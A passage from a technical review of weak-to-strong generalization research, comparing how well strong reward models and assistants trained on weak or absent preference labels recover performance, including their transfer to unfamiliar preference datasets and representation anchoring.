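That comparison is fair for some of the naive results, but not for the best classification results, where the confidence loss raised median recovery to nearly 80%. Median naive recovery in classification was above 20% with very weak supervisors, and naive recovery in chess ranged from about zero to more than 40%. Part of the 30% to 40% also depends on ground-truth early stopping. Without it, adding the improvement from generative finetuning to the usual 10% gives roughly 20% to 30%.

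In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Burns and colleagues were more cautious, describing optimal early stopping and bootstrapping only as "signs of life". In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described AI agents that achieved much higher recovery on other preference data, reaching 0.97 on a chat dataset with small open models.

### How the three settings differ

It is tempting to rank the tasks by recovery and conclude that weak supervision works worse the closer a task is to alignment. But the three settings differ in much more than their subject:

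| | Language classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 22 public datasets | Puzzles from one public website | One proprietary mixture of comparisons |
| Output | Yes or no | A move, written out | A score for each reply |
| Weak label | Probability | The supervisor's most likely move | Probability |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | Close to 0% | 50% |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
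| Examples per training batch | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, by match with weak labels | No | No |
| Main techniques tried | Confidence loss (large gain for large students), bootstrapping (small gain) | Bootstrapping (clear gain) | Confidence loss and bootstrapping (no gain), generative finetuning (10 to 20 points) |
| Strong student in the paper's headline figure | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A model at the level of GPT-3.5 |

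Some of these differences, such as early stopping, are probably too small to matter much. In classification, the stopping rule raised recovery by only around 5 percentage points compared with training to the end, and in reward modeling even perfect stopping added only about 5. Using the same rule in both settings would barely narrow the gap between 10% and 50% recovery.

The number of epochs can't easily explain the difference either. Large students in reward modeling were already getting worse before the end of their first epoch, so a second epoch would more likely have lowered their recovery than raised it.

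The headline figure is a less even comparison because it uses GPT-4's results for classification and chess but a smaller model's for reward modeling. Using GPT-4 rather than the smaller model makes recovery look higher in classification, where it rose with student size, and lower in chess, where it fell. The paper's fuller charts avoid this problem by showing a range of student sizes, and recovery in reward modeling is low across that range.

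The finding that naive recovery was lower in reward modeling than in typical classification looks reliable for these models and data. Whether chess or reward modeling had higher recovery depends on which models one compares, since chess recovery was no better than reward modeling recovery with the weakest supervisors.

The trend from "far from alignment" to "close to alignment" has much weaker support. The classification figure is a median over 22 widely varying datasets, while the reward modeling figure comes from a single mixture of data. Another preference dataset might have given 5% or 40%. The format, labels, training and subject also all changed together, so identifying which of them lowered recovery would require further experiments that change one at a time.

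### What the researchers concluded about RLHF

In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues write that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work." They use "may" instead of "will likely" in the abstract and throughout the version they published at a 2024 conference. The reasoning applies to all three settings, but most directly to reward modeling. If a strong model that learns from a weak supervisor ends up only slightly better than that supervisor, then a superhuman reward model that learns from people would judge only slightly better than people do, and would be unreliable on the behavior they can't evaluate.

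The small model in this experiment was trained to predict what people would choose, so its departures from their choices were mistakes. Low recovery might be good news if the student were following its supervisor's real preferences, since people might want a superhuman model to follow theirs closely instead of replacing them with others. But human labels for superhuman models may also contain mistakes, because people who can't understand two pieces of code may prefer the worse one. The experiment doesn't address whether anyone would keep collecting such labels once people were reduced to guessing.

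The low figure is reasonable evidence against relying on naive finetuning with weak preference labels. It is weaker evidence about RLHF as a whole, because the experiment did not include the reinforcement learning step and used small models' errors in place of human errors.

Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling did so much worse than classification, and they put the question first in their list of open scientific problems. In the 2024 version, they suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent the comparison task, which would fit the success of generative finetuning. In the talk that same year, they said they had some ideas but "really don't understand" the difference.

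## Later experiments that train strong models on weak or absent preference labels

Researchers outside OpenAI couldn't rerun the experiment behind the 10% figure, but they ran similar ones with open models and public preference data. Some of the resulting assistants matched or outperformed those trained on human labels, and a team at Anthropic trained reward models with no human labels. But most of these experiments didn't measure the reward model's accuracy, so they don't show directly whether recovery has improved.

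### Open models on tasks with definite answers

EleutherAI's 2024 replication covered language classification but not chess or reward modeling. It reproduced the basic effect, and the researchers then tried to strengthen it. They had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result. They added a confidence loss, which penalizes uncertain predictions. They also fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations to find and drop suspicious labels. None of these methods consistently beat ordinary training, and only the confidence loss showed signs of helping. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all of an 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge of these tasks.

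*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had more success, also on yes-or-no questions with definite answers. Its method uses weak labels only where the student doesn't already know the answer:

1. Train the strong model on science questions with true labels to predict whether it will answer a given question correctly.
2. If that predicted probability is above 0.8, use the strong model's own answer as the training label.
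3. Otherwise use the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

The student had 14 billion parameters (Qwen-14B), and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Weak supervisor | Dataset | Gap in points | Naive recovery | With confidence loss | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 28.7 | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 25.0 | 4% | −11% | 15% |
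| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 22.6 | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 9.6 | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 11.0 | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 10.6 | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Naive finetuning on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor recovered only 4% of the gap between the supervisor and the strong model's ceiling, less than was usual for reward modeling in 2023. The gap was 25 points, so noise in a small denominator can't explain the low figure. Recovery can evidently be very low even when every question has a factual answer.

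Part of the selective method's advantage comes from the extra science questions. The researchers also trained a student on those questions and the weak labels, without using the questions to decide which labels to trust. With the Qwen supervisor, this raised recovery on SciQ from 45% to 64%, and choosing between labels raised it to 71%. Choosing between labels mattered more on CosmosQA, where recovery rose from 21% to 30% with the extra questions and to 45% with the full method.

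Nobody has shown that this method would work for preferences. The strong model's predictions of its own success carried over well from one set of science questions to another, but on grade-school math they were no better than guessing. A version for preference data would need some trustworthy preference labels to train the first step, and it would have to predict when the strong model can correctly pick the reply people prefer.

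### Reward models trained on public comparisons

Two related papers did train reward models on public preference data. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* changes the loss. Under the ordinary loss, a hesitant weak label pulls the student toward hesitation. The reverse version swaps the weak label q and the student's prediction p:

reverse loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

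The slope of the reverse cross-entropy loss with respect to the student's probability p is −log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the weak supervisor's probability. If the weak supervisor is a reward model, log(q / (1 − q)) is the difference between its scores for the two replies. A pair with nearly equal scores therefore has almost no effect on the student, while a pair with very different scores pushes it strongly toward the higher-scoring reply. Students trained with reverse losses outperformed those trained with ordinary losses in most settings.

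The paper also proves that a student trained with a closely related loss, the reverse KL divergence, must beat its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The proof assumes that training changes only the student's last layer and that some setting of that layer would reproduce the true labels exactly, which is a lot to assume for preferences.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pretraining a student needs before it can beat its supervisor. They took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Using public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, they trained each version as a reward model on labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters.

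Students from the earliest stages of pretraining, such as the first 15 versions of Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. With more pretraining, the students' accuracy rose past their supervisors' and eventually leveled off, though it fluctuated a good deal. So weak-to-strong generalization occurs on open preference data, given enough pretraining. But Yao and colleagues report accuracy instead of recovery, and they trained only a final layer on top of a frozen model, while the 2023 experiment finetuned the whole model.

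### Trusting confident labels

Other researchers skipped the strong reward model and trained an assistant directly on weak preference labels. They used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which applies the pairwise loss from reward modeling to the assistant itself. In place of a reward model's score r(x, y), DPO uses

β log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x))

where π is the probability that the assistant produces the reply, π_ref is the probability before preference training, and β is a constant. Training makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to where the assistant started.

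Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model as a reward model on 30% of a preference dataset and had it label the other 70%. The small model was either OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, or Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion. They then trained a larger assistant on the new labels, multiplying the loss on each pair by the annotator's confidence:

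weight = 2 × (σ(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply) − 0.5)

Equal scores give a weight of 0. A lead of 0.8 gives about 0.38, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.91.

They compared this assistant with two others. One was trained on the dataset's own labels for the same 70%, and the other was trained by an earlier method of Leitian Tao and Yixuan Li, which treats all weak labels alike. Each assistant's score is the share of prompts on which a separate, already trained reward model rates its reply above the one it gave before preference training. A score of 50% means no improvement.

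| Annotator and student | Data | Dataset's own labels | Tao and Li's weak labels | Confidence-weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125M to 13B | HH-RLHF (chat) | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| OPT, 125M to 13B | TL;DR (summaries) | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| OPT, 125M to 13B | UltraFeedback (chat) | 61.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen, 0.5B to 14B | HH-RLHF | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, 0.5B to 14B | TL;DR | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
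| Qwen, 0.5B to 14B | UltraFeedback | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 |

Afzali and colleagues repeated this with two variants of DPO. Across all 18 comparisons, the confidence-weighted labels beat the datasets' own labels 17 times, and Tao and Li's labels beat them 10 times. The datasets' own labels came mostly from humans, but UltraFeedback's came from an AI model.

These results are striking because the annotators agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. They fit the 2023 finding that keeping only a supervisor's most confident labels helps when the labels are not very accurate.

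Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the scores vary erratically. With human labels on HH-RLHF, for example, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student scored 71.5% and the 2.7-billion-parameter one 55.1%. The assistants also had different starting points. Before preference training, each learned to imitate the replies that its own labels marked as preferred. The score measures improvement over that start, so an assistant with a worse start has more room to improve. For these reasons, the results don't show that a half-billion-parameter model understands human preferences better than people do.

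The results with Tao and Li's method give the best reason to doubt that the score mainly reflects how well an assistant has learned the preferences in the dataset. Afzali and colleagues found that a Qwen annotator trained with this method agreed with the human labels on only 52.6% of HH-RLHF pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yet the 14-billion-parameter assistant trained on such labels scored 81.4%, against 78.8% with the human labels. Perhaps the annotator tends to choose a style of reply that the reward model used as the judge also scores highly.

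The advantage also shrinks as the student grows. On HH-RLHF, confidence weighting beat human labels by 9.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student but by only 1.8 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger students start from a higher level, which may explain some of the decline, but the trend is still unfavorable for a method meant to supervise much stronger models.

### Combining several weak supervisors

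*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) examines supervisors that label unfamiliar data. For example, a radiologist used to one kind of scanner may misread images from another. In the experiments, the student is trained and tested on the same kind of data, but the supervisors were trained on a different kind.

RAVEN trains a student model on a weighted average of predictions from several weak supervisors, and it adjusts the weights as the student learns. An untrained student could put all the weight on whichever supervisor happens to agree with it, so RAVEN first trains the student with equal weights on examples where all supervisors agree. In image classification, the supervisor that ended up with the most weight was usually the most accurate, even though RAVEN doesn't use the true labels.

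Jeon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with a version of DPO, using preference labels from three half-billion-parameter models. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives win rates, with recovery in brackets.

| Supervisors' data | Student's data | Weak | Naive | Three supervisors, equal weights | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.5 (23%) | 61.4 (22%) | 63.6 (53%) | 67.0 |
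| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.4 (22%) | 62.7 (41%) | 64.0 (59%) | 67.0 |
| Summaries | Human-like conversation | 57.5 | 67.9 (41%) | 68.1 (42%) | 70.4 (50%) | 83.0 |

RAVEN roughly doubled recovery on harmlessness compared with naive training, raising the win rate by 2 to 3 points. Oddly, its recovery was higher when the supervisors had learned from helpfulness data than from harmlessness data. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the student's training set, which was three times as large in the helpfulness case. The weak and ceiling scores are identical in both cases despite the different data, so Jeon and colleagues seem to have reused one pair of baselines, which makes the recovery figures less exact.

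The three supervisors differed only in their random seeds. Combining them can remove errors that only one makes, but not errors they all make. Human annotators probably differ more, but they would also share some blind spots when judging a superhuman model.

### Reward models trained without human labels

If weak labels mainly indicate which of a model's existing abilities to use, perhaps the model could do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels the data itself. ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

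score = α × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The second term rules out labelings that rank A above B and also B above A. Without this second term, the search on preference data almost always ended with the same label on every example.

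Trying every possible labeling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, with the labeled examples as context.
3. Resolve any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

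On Alpaca, a public dataset of paired replies, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters chose the better reply 68.0% of the time after training on its own ICM labels and 65.5% after training on human labels. The comparison slightly favors ICM, because each human training label came from one person while the test labels were majority votes among four people. The test set also had only 933 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

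Wen and colleagues then trained reward models from Claude models, some with ICM and some on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of reply pairs. ICM with 5,000 unlabeled pairs easily beat training on 512 human labels. Against 5,000 human labels, it was slightly ahead for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and behind for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two hard parts of the benchmark, most reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels got 66% right. The strong model therefore still learned something from good human labels that it did not find on its own.

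Finally, Wen and colleagues trained two Claude 4 Sonnet assistants by reinforcement learning, one against each Sonnet reward model, and scored them with a reward model built from the larger Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants scored equally on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. These results support a more modest claim than the first version of the paper, from June 2025, in which the researchers reported that a Haiku reward model and a Haiku assistant both outperformed their human-supervised counterparts.

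*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies ICM to moral judgments. A Mistral-based reward model trained this way, starting from 4,000 examples, was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

ICM can find only concepts already prominent in the pretrained model. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task reveals that preference. A company would have the same problem if its policy differed from the usual idea of a good answer.

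The model may also settle on the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods on political statements. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about truth. In another test, which mixed math solutions with political opinions, a relative of ICM that uses less compute marked every liberal opinion as correct. Canavan and colleagues warn that standard preference datasets probably make such methods look better than they would be in the situations that matter most, where nobody has true labels to reveal the failure.

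### Why these results can't be set beside the 10%

The 2023 figure is a share of a gap in reward model accuracy, and few of the later experiments report anything comparable:

| Experiment | Source of labels | What the researchers scored | Recovery reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective training | One weak model | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 15% to 71% |
| Yao and colleagues | One weak model | Reward model accuracy | None |
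| Afzali and colleagues | One weak model, weighted by confidence | Assistant's replies, judged by another reward model | None |
| Jeon and colleagues | Three weak models | Assistant's replies, judged by GPT-4o | 50% to 59% of the gap in win rate |
| Wen and colleagues | The strong model itself | Reward model accuracy, and assistant's replies judged by another reward model | None, as there is no weak supervisor |

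A score for the finished assistant can't be converted into reward model accuracy. An assistant may improve a great deal from labels only slightly better than chance, as long as they push it toward responses the judge favors. The judge also makes errors, and an assistant that makes the same ones will score too high.

RAVEN's results look closest to a direct comparison with the 2023 work, because Jeon and colleagues use the same recovery formula. But even their naive student, trained with no new technique, recovered 22% to 41%, two to four times the usual 2023 figure. The models, data, training method and measure all differ from 2023, so it is unclear which of them raised the number.

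Two later sets of experiments measure recovery on preference accuracy itself. Le and colleagues ran one, and also tested their student models on unfamiliar preference datasets. The other is Anthropic's work with AI agents.

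## Weakly supervised reward models tested on unfamiliar preference data

A company trains its reward model on a limited set of comparisons and then uses it to score responses to many other prompts. Most weak-to-strong experiments test students only on held-out examples from their training dataset, but Le and colleagues also tested theirs on other preference datasets. Most naively finetuned students came close to the strong ceiling on familiar data but fell well short of what a strong model can do on unfamiliar data. Most of that shortfall also appeared in strong models trained on true labels.

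### Training on one dataset and testing on others

Le and colleagues used three public helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three public harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained on one dataset at a time, then tested on held-back pairs from that dataset (in-distribution) and on the other two datasets in the same category (out-of-distribution), which neither the supervisor nor the student had trained on.

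The datasets in a category differ in many ways. Preferred replies average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labeled both datasets, while GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. A student may therefore fail on a new dataset because the text is unfamiliar or because the labels follow different criteria, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

As in 2023, the supervisor and the student each got half of the training data. One pair of models came from the Llama family, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the other from Qwen3, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion. Each result averages three runs. The six datasets and two model families gave 12 training setups and 24 tests on unfamiliar data.

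Le and colleagues compared their own method with naive finetuning, the confidence loss and a method called SEAM. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed SEAM to improve the weak labels by letting the strong model advise the supervisor:

1. The strong model picks a relevant principle from a list of 11, such as objectivity or privacy protection, and writes an assessment of the two replies.
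2. It adds more principles as long as they make it more certain which reply is better.
3. The weak supervisor reads the assessment and chooses a reply.
4. The researchers discard the half of the pairs with the least informative assessments.

### Measuring transfer

Let A_w(S, E) be the accuracy on dataset E of a weak supervisor trained on dataset S, and A_m(S, E) the accuracy of the strong student trained on that supervisor's labels. Le and colleagues use three measures, here under simpler names:

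- source gain = A_m(S, S) − A_w(S, S)
- transfer gain = A_m(S, T) − A_w(S, T), where T is an unfamiliar dataset
- net transfer score = transfer gain − max(0, A_w(S, S) − A_m(S, S))

The source gain is the student's raw gain on familiar data, and the transfer gain is the same measure on unfamiliar data. The net score is the transfer gain minus any accuracy the student lost relative to its supervisor on the familiar data.

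A student can have a positive transfer gain and still be poor at the new task. After training on HelpSteer3, the naive Llama student judged only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. Its transfer gain was positive, at 1.5 points, because its supervisor scored 53.0%.

### Two extreme results

Two of the paper's examples show how far results on familiar and unfamiliar data can diverge. In one, a Qwen student trained with the confidence loss had a recovery of 1,537.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF but a net transfer score of −0.39 on Anthropic Harmless. In the other, a Llama student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 had transfer gains of 9.95 and 6.25 points but a source gain of −15.67. The paper's appendix gives the accuracies behind these figures:

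| Student and training data | Test data | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong model with true source labels | Gain over supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, confidence loss, PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 89.20 | 88.05 | 1.23 |
| | Anthropic Harmless | 63.58 | 63.19 | 64.53 | −0.39 |
| | RAIL | 81.50 | 83.04 | 81.50 | 1.54 |
| Llama, SEAM, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 58.36 | 79.34 | −15.67 |
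| | Anthropic Helpful | 52.96 | 62.91 | 60.98 | 9.95 |
| | UltraFeedback | 63.89 | 70.14 | 73.50 | 6.25 |

The 1,537.5% recovery is a gain of 1.23 points divided by a gap of 0.08 points between the supervisor and the ceiling. That gap is about one pair in the PKU-SafeRLHF test set of 1,222. The loss on Anthropic Harmless is also small, at about 9 of 2,298 pairs, and both models' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.77 points across runs. The same student beat its supervisor by 1.54 points on RAIL, so the Anthropic Harmless loss is weak evidence that students fail on new data.

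SEAM's net transfer scores are 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72 on Anthropic Helpful and 6.25 − 15.67 = −9.42 on UltraFeedback, and these losses are far too large to be noise. The student did learn something general about good replies, since it beat even the strong model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels on Anthropic Helpful. But it was much worse than its supervisor at predicting the preferences in HelpSteer3 itself.

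The supervisors here had already learned each dataset's preferences from thousands of true labels. SEAM may have done so badly because its advice, based on general principles, led them away from what they had learned. In Li and colleagues' own tests, the supervisor was a general assistant that hadn't trained on the dataset's labels, and SEAM raised its average label accuracy from 54.6% to 66.3%.

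Averages over all the setups are less dramatic. Naive students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data. Their average lead, calculated from the paper's accuracies, was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data. Dividing the average gains by the average gaps gives a recovery of about 54% on familiar data and about 68% on unfamiliar data, where the ceiling is the strong model trained on true source labels. By this measure, weak-to-strong generalization transferred rather well.

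### How much accuracy weak labels cost

Students look worse when compared with a strong model trained on true labels from the unfamiliar dataset. Naive students were within a point of the strong ceiling, or above it, in 9 of the 12 training setups, and fell short by 1.01 points on average. On unfamiliar data, they fell 6.37 points short of a strong model trained on that data.

Le and colleagues split this shortfall into the loss from training on true labels from a dataset other than the test dataset, and the further loss from replacing those labels with weak ones. For example, the naive Llama student trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful. A strong model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.64%, and one trained on true HelpSteer3 labels scored 60.98%. The change of dataset therefore accounts for 11.66 points of the student's 18.22-point shortfall, and the weak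 labels account for the other 6.56.

The weak labels usually cost less than in that example:

| Method | Average shortfall on familiar data | Average shortfall on unfamiliar data | Part due to change of dataset | Part due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |

About four-fifths of the shortfall for naive students on unfamiliar data would have occurred even with perfect labels. Weak labels reduced performance by about one point on both familiar and unfamiliar test data.

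The average loss of 5.22 points from changing datasets is probably an underestimate because of unusual results on PKU-SafeRLHF. Strong models trained on its true labels scored 88% to 89% on its test pairs, but strong models trained on RAIL scored 95% to 96% on the same pairs. Changing datasets therefore counts as an improvement whenever PKU-SafeRLHF is the test set. Without those four cases, the average loss is 7.4 points.

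The split also depends on the favorable assumption that the supervisor labels the same kind of data it trained on, so that only the final test is unfamiliar. Jeon and colleagues found that the damage can be much greater when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data. In image classification, naive students recovered 61% of the gap when the supervisor labeled familiar kinds of photographs, but only about 2% on average across three datasets of images from unfamiliar camera locations, hospitals or time periods. With 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, students did worse than their supervisors. The effect was milder for ratings of Amazon reviews, where naive recovery ranged from 31% to 53% with familiar reviewers and from 11% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

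### Ordinary reward models on new data

Research on reward models trained without weak supervision also finds large losses on new data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using the datasets' own labels. Each reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all four on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabeled:

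| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (includes both Anthropic datasets) | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8 |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2 |

Training on another dataset lowered scores by 3.8 to 8.2 points. In the weak-to-strong experiment, strong models trained on true labels scored 2.2 to 5.8 points lower when moved from another helpfulness dataset to UltraFeedback.

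Pukdee and colleagues attribute such differences to two properties of the training data, margin and connectivity. Margin is how far apart the learned scores of two replies typically are, and a small error is less likely to reverse their ranking when the margin is wide. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test data. PKU-SafeRLHF had a margin similar to UltraFeedback's but less than a tenth of its connectivity to the test set, which makes sense because PKU-SafeRLHF is about safety and the test set covers general requests. SHP had the highest connectivity of the four but the smallest margin.

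Rewording a reply can be enough to make a reward model less accurate. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on paraphrased and translated versions of its replies. Ordinary reward models, which score a reply with a separate output layer, became less accurate. Implicit reward models, which score a reply by its probability as DPO does, were more sensitive to wording. In a simpler test with statements of agreement and disagreement, ordinary reward models judged every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit ones got about 2% right. On new subjects such as mathematics and code, however, implicit reward models did as well as ordinary ones or better.

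A reward model may also be used for people whose preferences differ from the average labeler's. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 1,097 items, each containing four replies in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each reply comes with a prompt written to make it the best of the four. The paper tested 24 configurations, including specialized reward models and general language models acting as judges. None chose correctly in more than 70.0% of pairs (guessing would give 50%) or picked the best of four replies more than 49.3% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the replies identically for three wordings of the same request only 58% of the time. AI models wrote both the prompts and the replies, so real users' requests might give different results.

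These reward models had no deliberately weakened supervisor, so transfer failure is a general weakness of reward models. Better weak-to-strong methods alone would not remove it.

### Representation drift and anchoring

Le and colleagues suspect that weakly supervised finetuning shifts the student's hidden states toward features of the source dataset. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that encodes what a language model has computed so far at a given token, and a reward model calculates its score from these states. If finetuning fits them to one dataset, the student may lose broader information about what makes a reply good.

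A result from Razin and colleagues shows why hidden states affect transfer. Suppose training changes only the output layer. One training step on a pair with a chosen and a rejected reply then changes the score of some new reply in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is a reply's hidden state and the dot is the inner product, which is larger when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The new reply's score rises if its hidden state aligns better with the chosen reply's than with the rejected one's. If hidden states capture meaning, the lesson carries over to replies with different wording. If they mostly capture the quirks of one dataset, it may not.

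Representation anchoring, the proposed fix, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model from before finetuning and penalizes the student for moving away from it. For a prompt x with replies a and b, the loss is

loss = weak-label loss + λ · (D(x, a) + D(x, b))

D(x, y) = (1 / (T · d)) · Σ ‖h_t − h_t^ref‖²

Here h_t is the student's final-layer hidden state at token t of the reply, h_t^ref is the frozen copy's, T is the number of tokens in the reply and d is the length of each hidden state. D is the average squared change per hidden-state entry. With the chosen weight of λ = 0.0001, an average squared change of 100 on both replies adds 0.02 to the loss. Anchoring made training about 14% slower in one representative run, and the frozen copy isn't needed after training.

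Anchored students had the best or tied-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other three methods. This count overstates the transfer results because it combines 12 source gains, 24 transfer gains and 24 net scores, and the net score equals the transfer gain whenever a student hasn't lost accuracy on its source dataset. Some of the anchored results also don't match the accuracies in the appendix, which would give a count of 36. In the 24 tests of accuracy on unfamiliar data, anchoring came first in 11, SEAM in 7, naive finetuning in 4 and the confidence loss in 2.

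Anchoring produced a modest but useful average improvement of about a point on both unfamiliar and familiar data. It reduced the shortfall on unfamiliar data from 6.37 points to 5.45, which removed most of the part due to weak labels. On familiar data, it turned a shortfall of 1.01 points into a lead of 0.11. If anchoring mainly stopped students from specializing in the source dataset, it should have helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Perhaps it mainly keeps students from learning the supervisor's errors.

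There is some direct evidence of drift in the students' hidden states, which generally stayed closer to the original model's in anchored students than in naive ones. Le and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the frozen hidden states of Llama students, using true HelpSteer3 labels. The classifier was more accurate with the anchored student's hidden states than with the naive student's, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. But less drift isn't always better, since stronger anchoring kept the hidden states closer to the original and lowered accuracy.

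Other ways of limiting finetuning gave part of the benefit. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early raised the transfer gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 3.80 points, while anchoring raised it to 8.19. Penalizing changes to the model's weights did better than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.03 against 7.93) but worse on Anthropic Helpful (4.16). The researchers had chosen λ in this same setup, so it may favor their method.

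Drift can't be the whole explanation for poor transfer, because the frozen models that Pukdee and colleagues used could not drift and still lost accuracy on a new dataset. Weak supervision also doesn't have to destroy general features. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can learn the supervised task from weak labels and keep its pretrained features for other tasks.

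Anchoring failed most clearly when the Qwen student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The anchored student scored 56.8%, 2.6 points below its supervisor, and changing the strength or layer of the anchoring didn't solve the problem. A strong Qwen model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels also fell below the supervisor, by 1.0 point, so the two datasets may reward different things.

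### Students that were already assistants

The students in this experiment, unlike those that Burns and colleagues used, had already undergone instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers commonly use human preference data to build assistants, so these students may have learned a good deal about human preferences before they saw any weak labels. If so, recovery would partly depend on earlier, reliable supervision that people could not provide for tasks they can't judge.

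The supervisors, like the students, were already instruction-tuned assistants, and they were also trained on true labels from each dataset. They trailed the strong ceiling by only 2.2 points on average, which is why so many of the recovery figures are unusable. Instruction tuning also affects what anchoring preserves, because anchoring holds the student close to an assistant whose hidden states may already separate good replies from bad ones. A student that has only been pretrained might have less that is worth preserving.

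Li and colleagues did use such a student, Qwen2-7B, with an instruction-tuned supervisor of 1.5 billion parameters. Naive recovery was 64% on Anthropic Helpful but −30% on Anthropic Harmless. In the later experiment, naive students recovered 123% and 161% on Anthropic Harmless. Li and colleagues suggest that a strong model without alignment training doesn't understand what people consider harmful. However, their supervisor agreed with the dataset's labels on only 44.5% of harmlessness test pairs, worse than guessing, so poor labels could also explain the negative recovery. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training versions of the same student from before and after instruction tuning on the same weak labels.

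## AI agents working on a chat preference task in 2026

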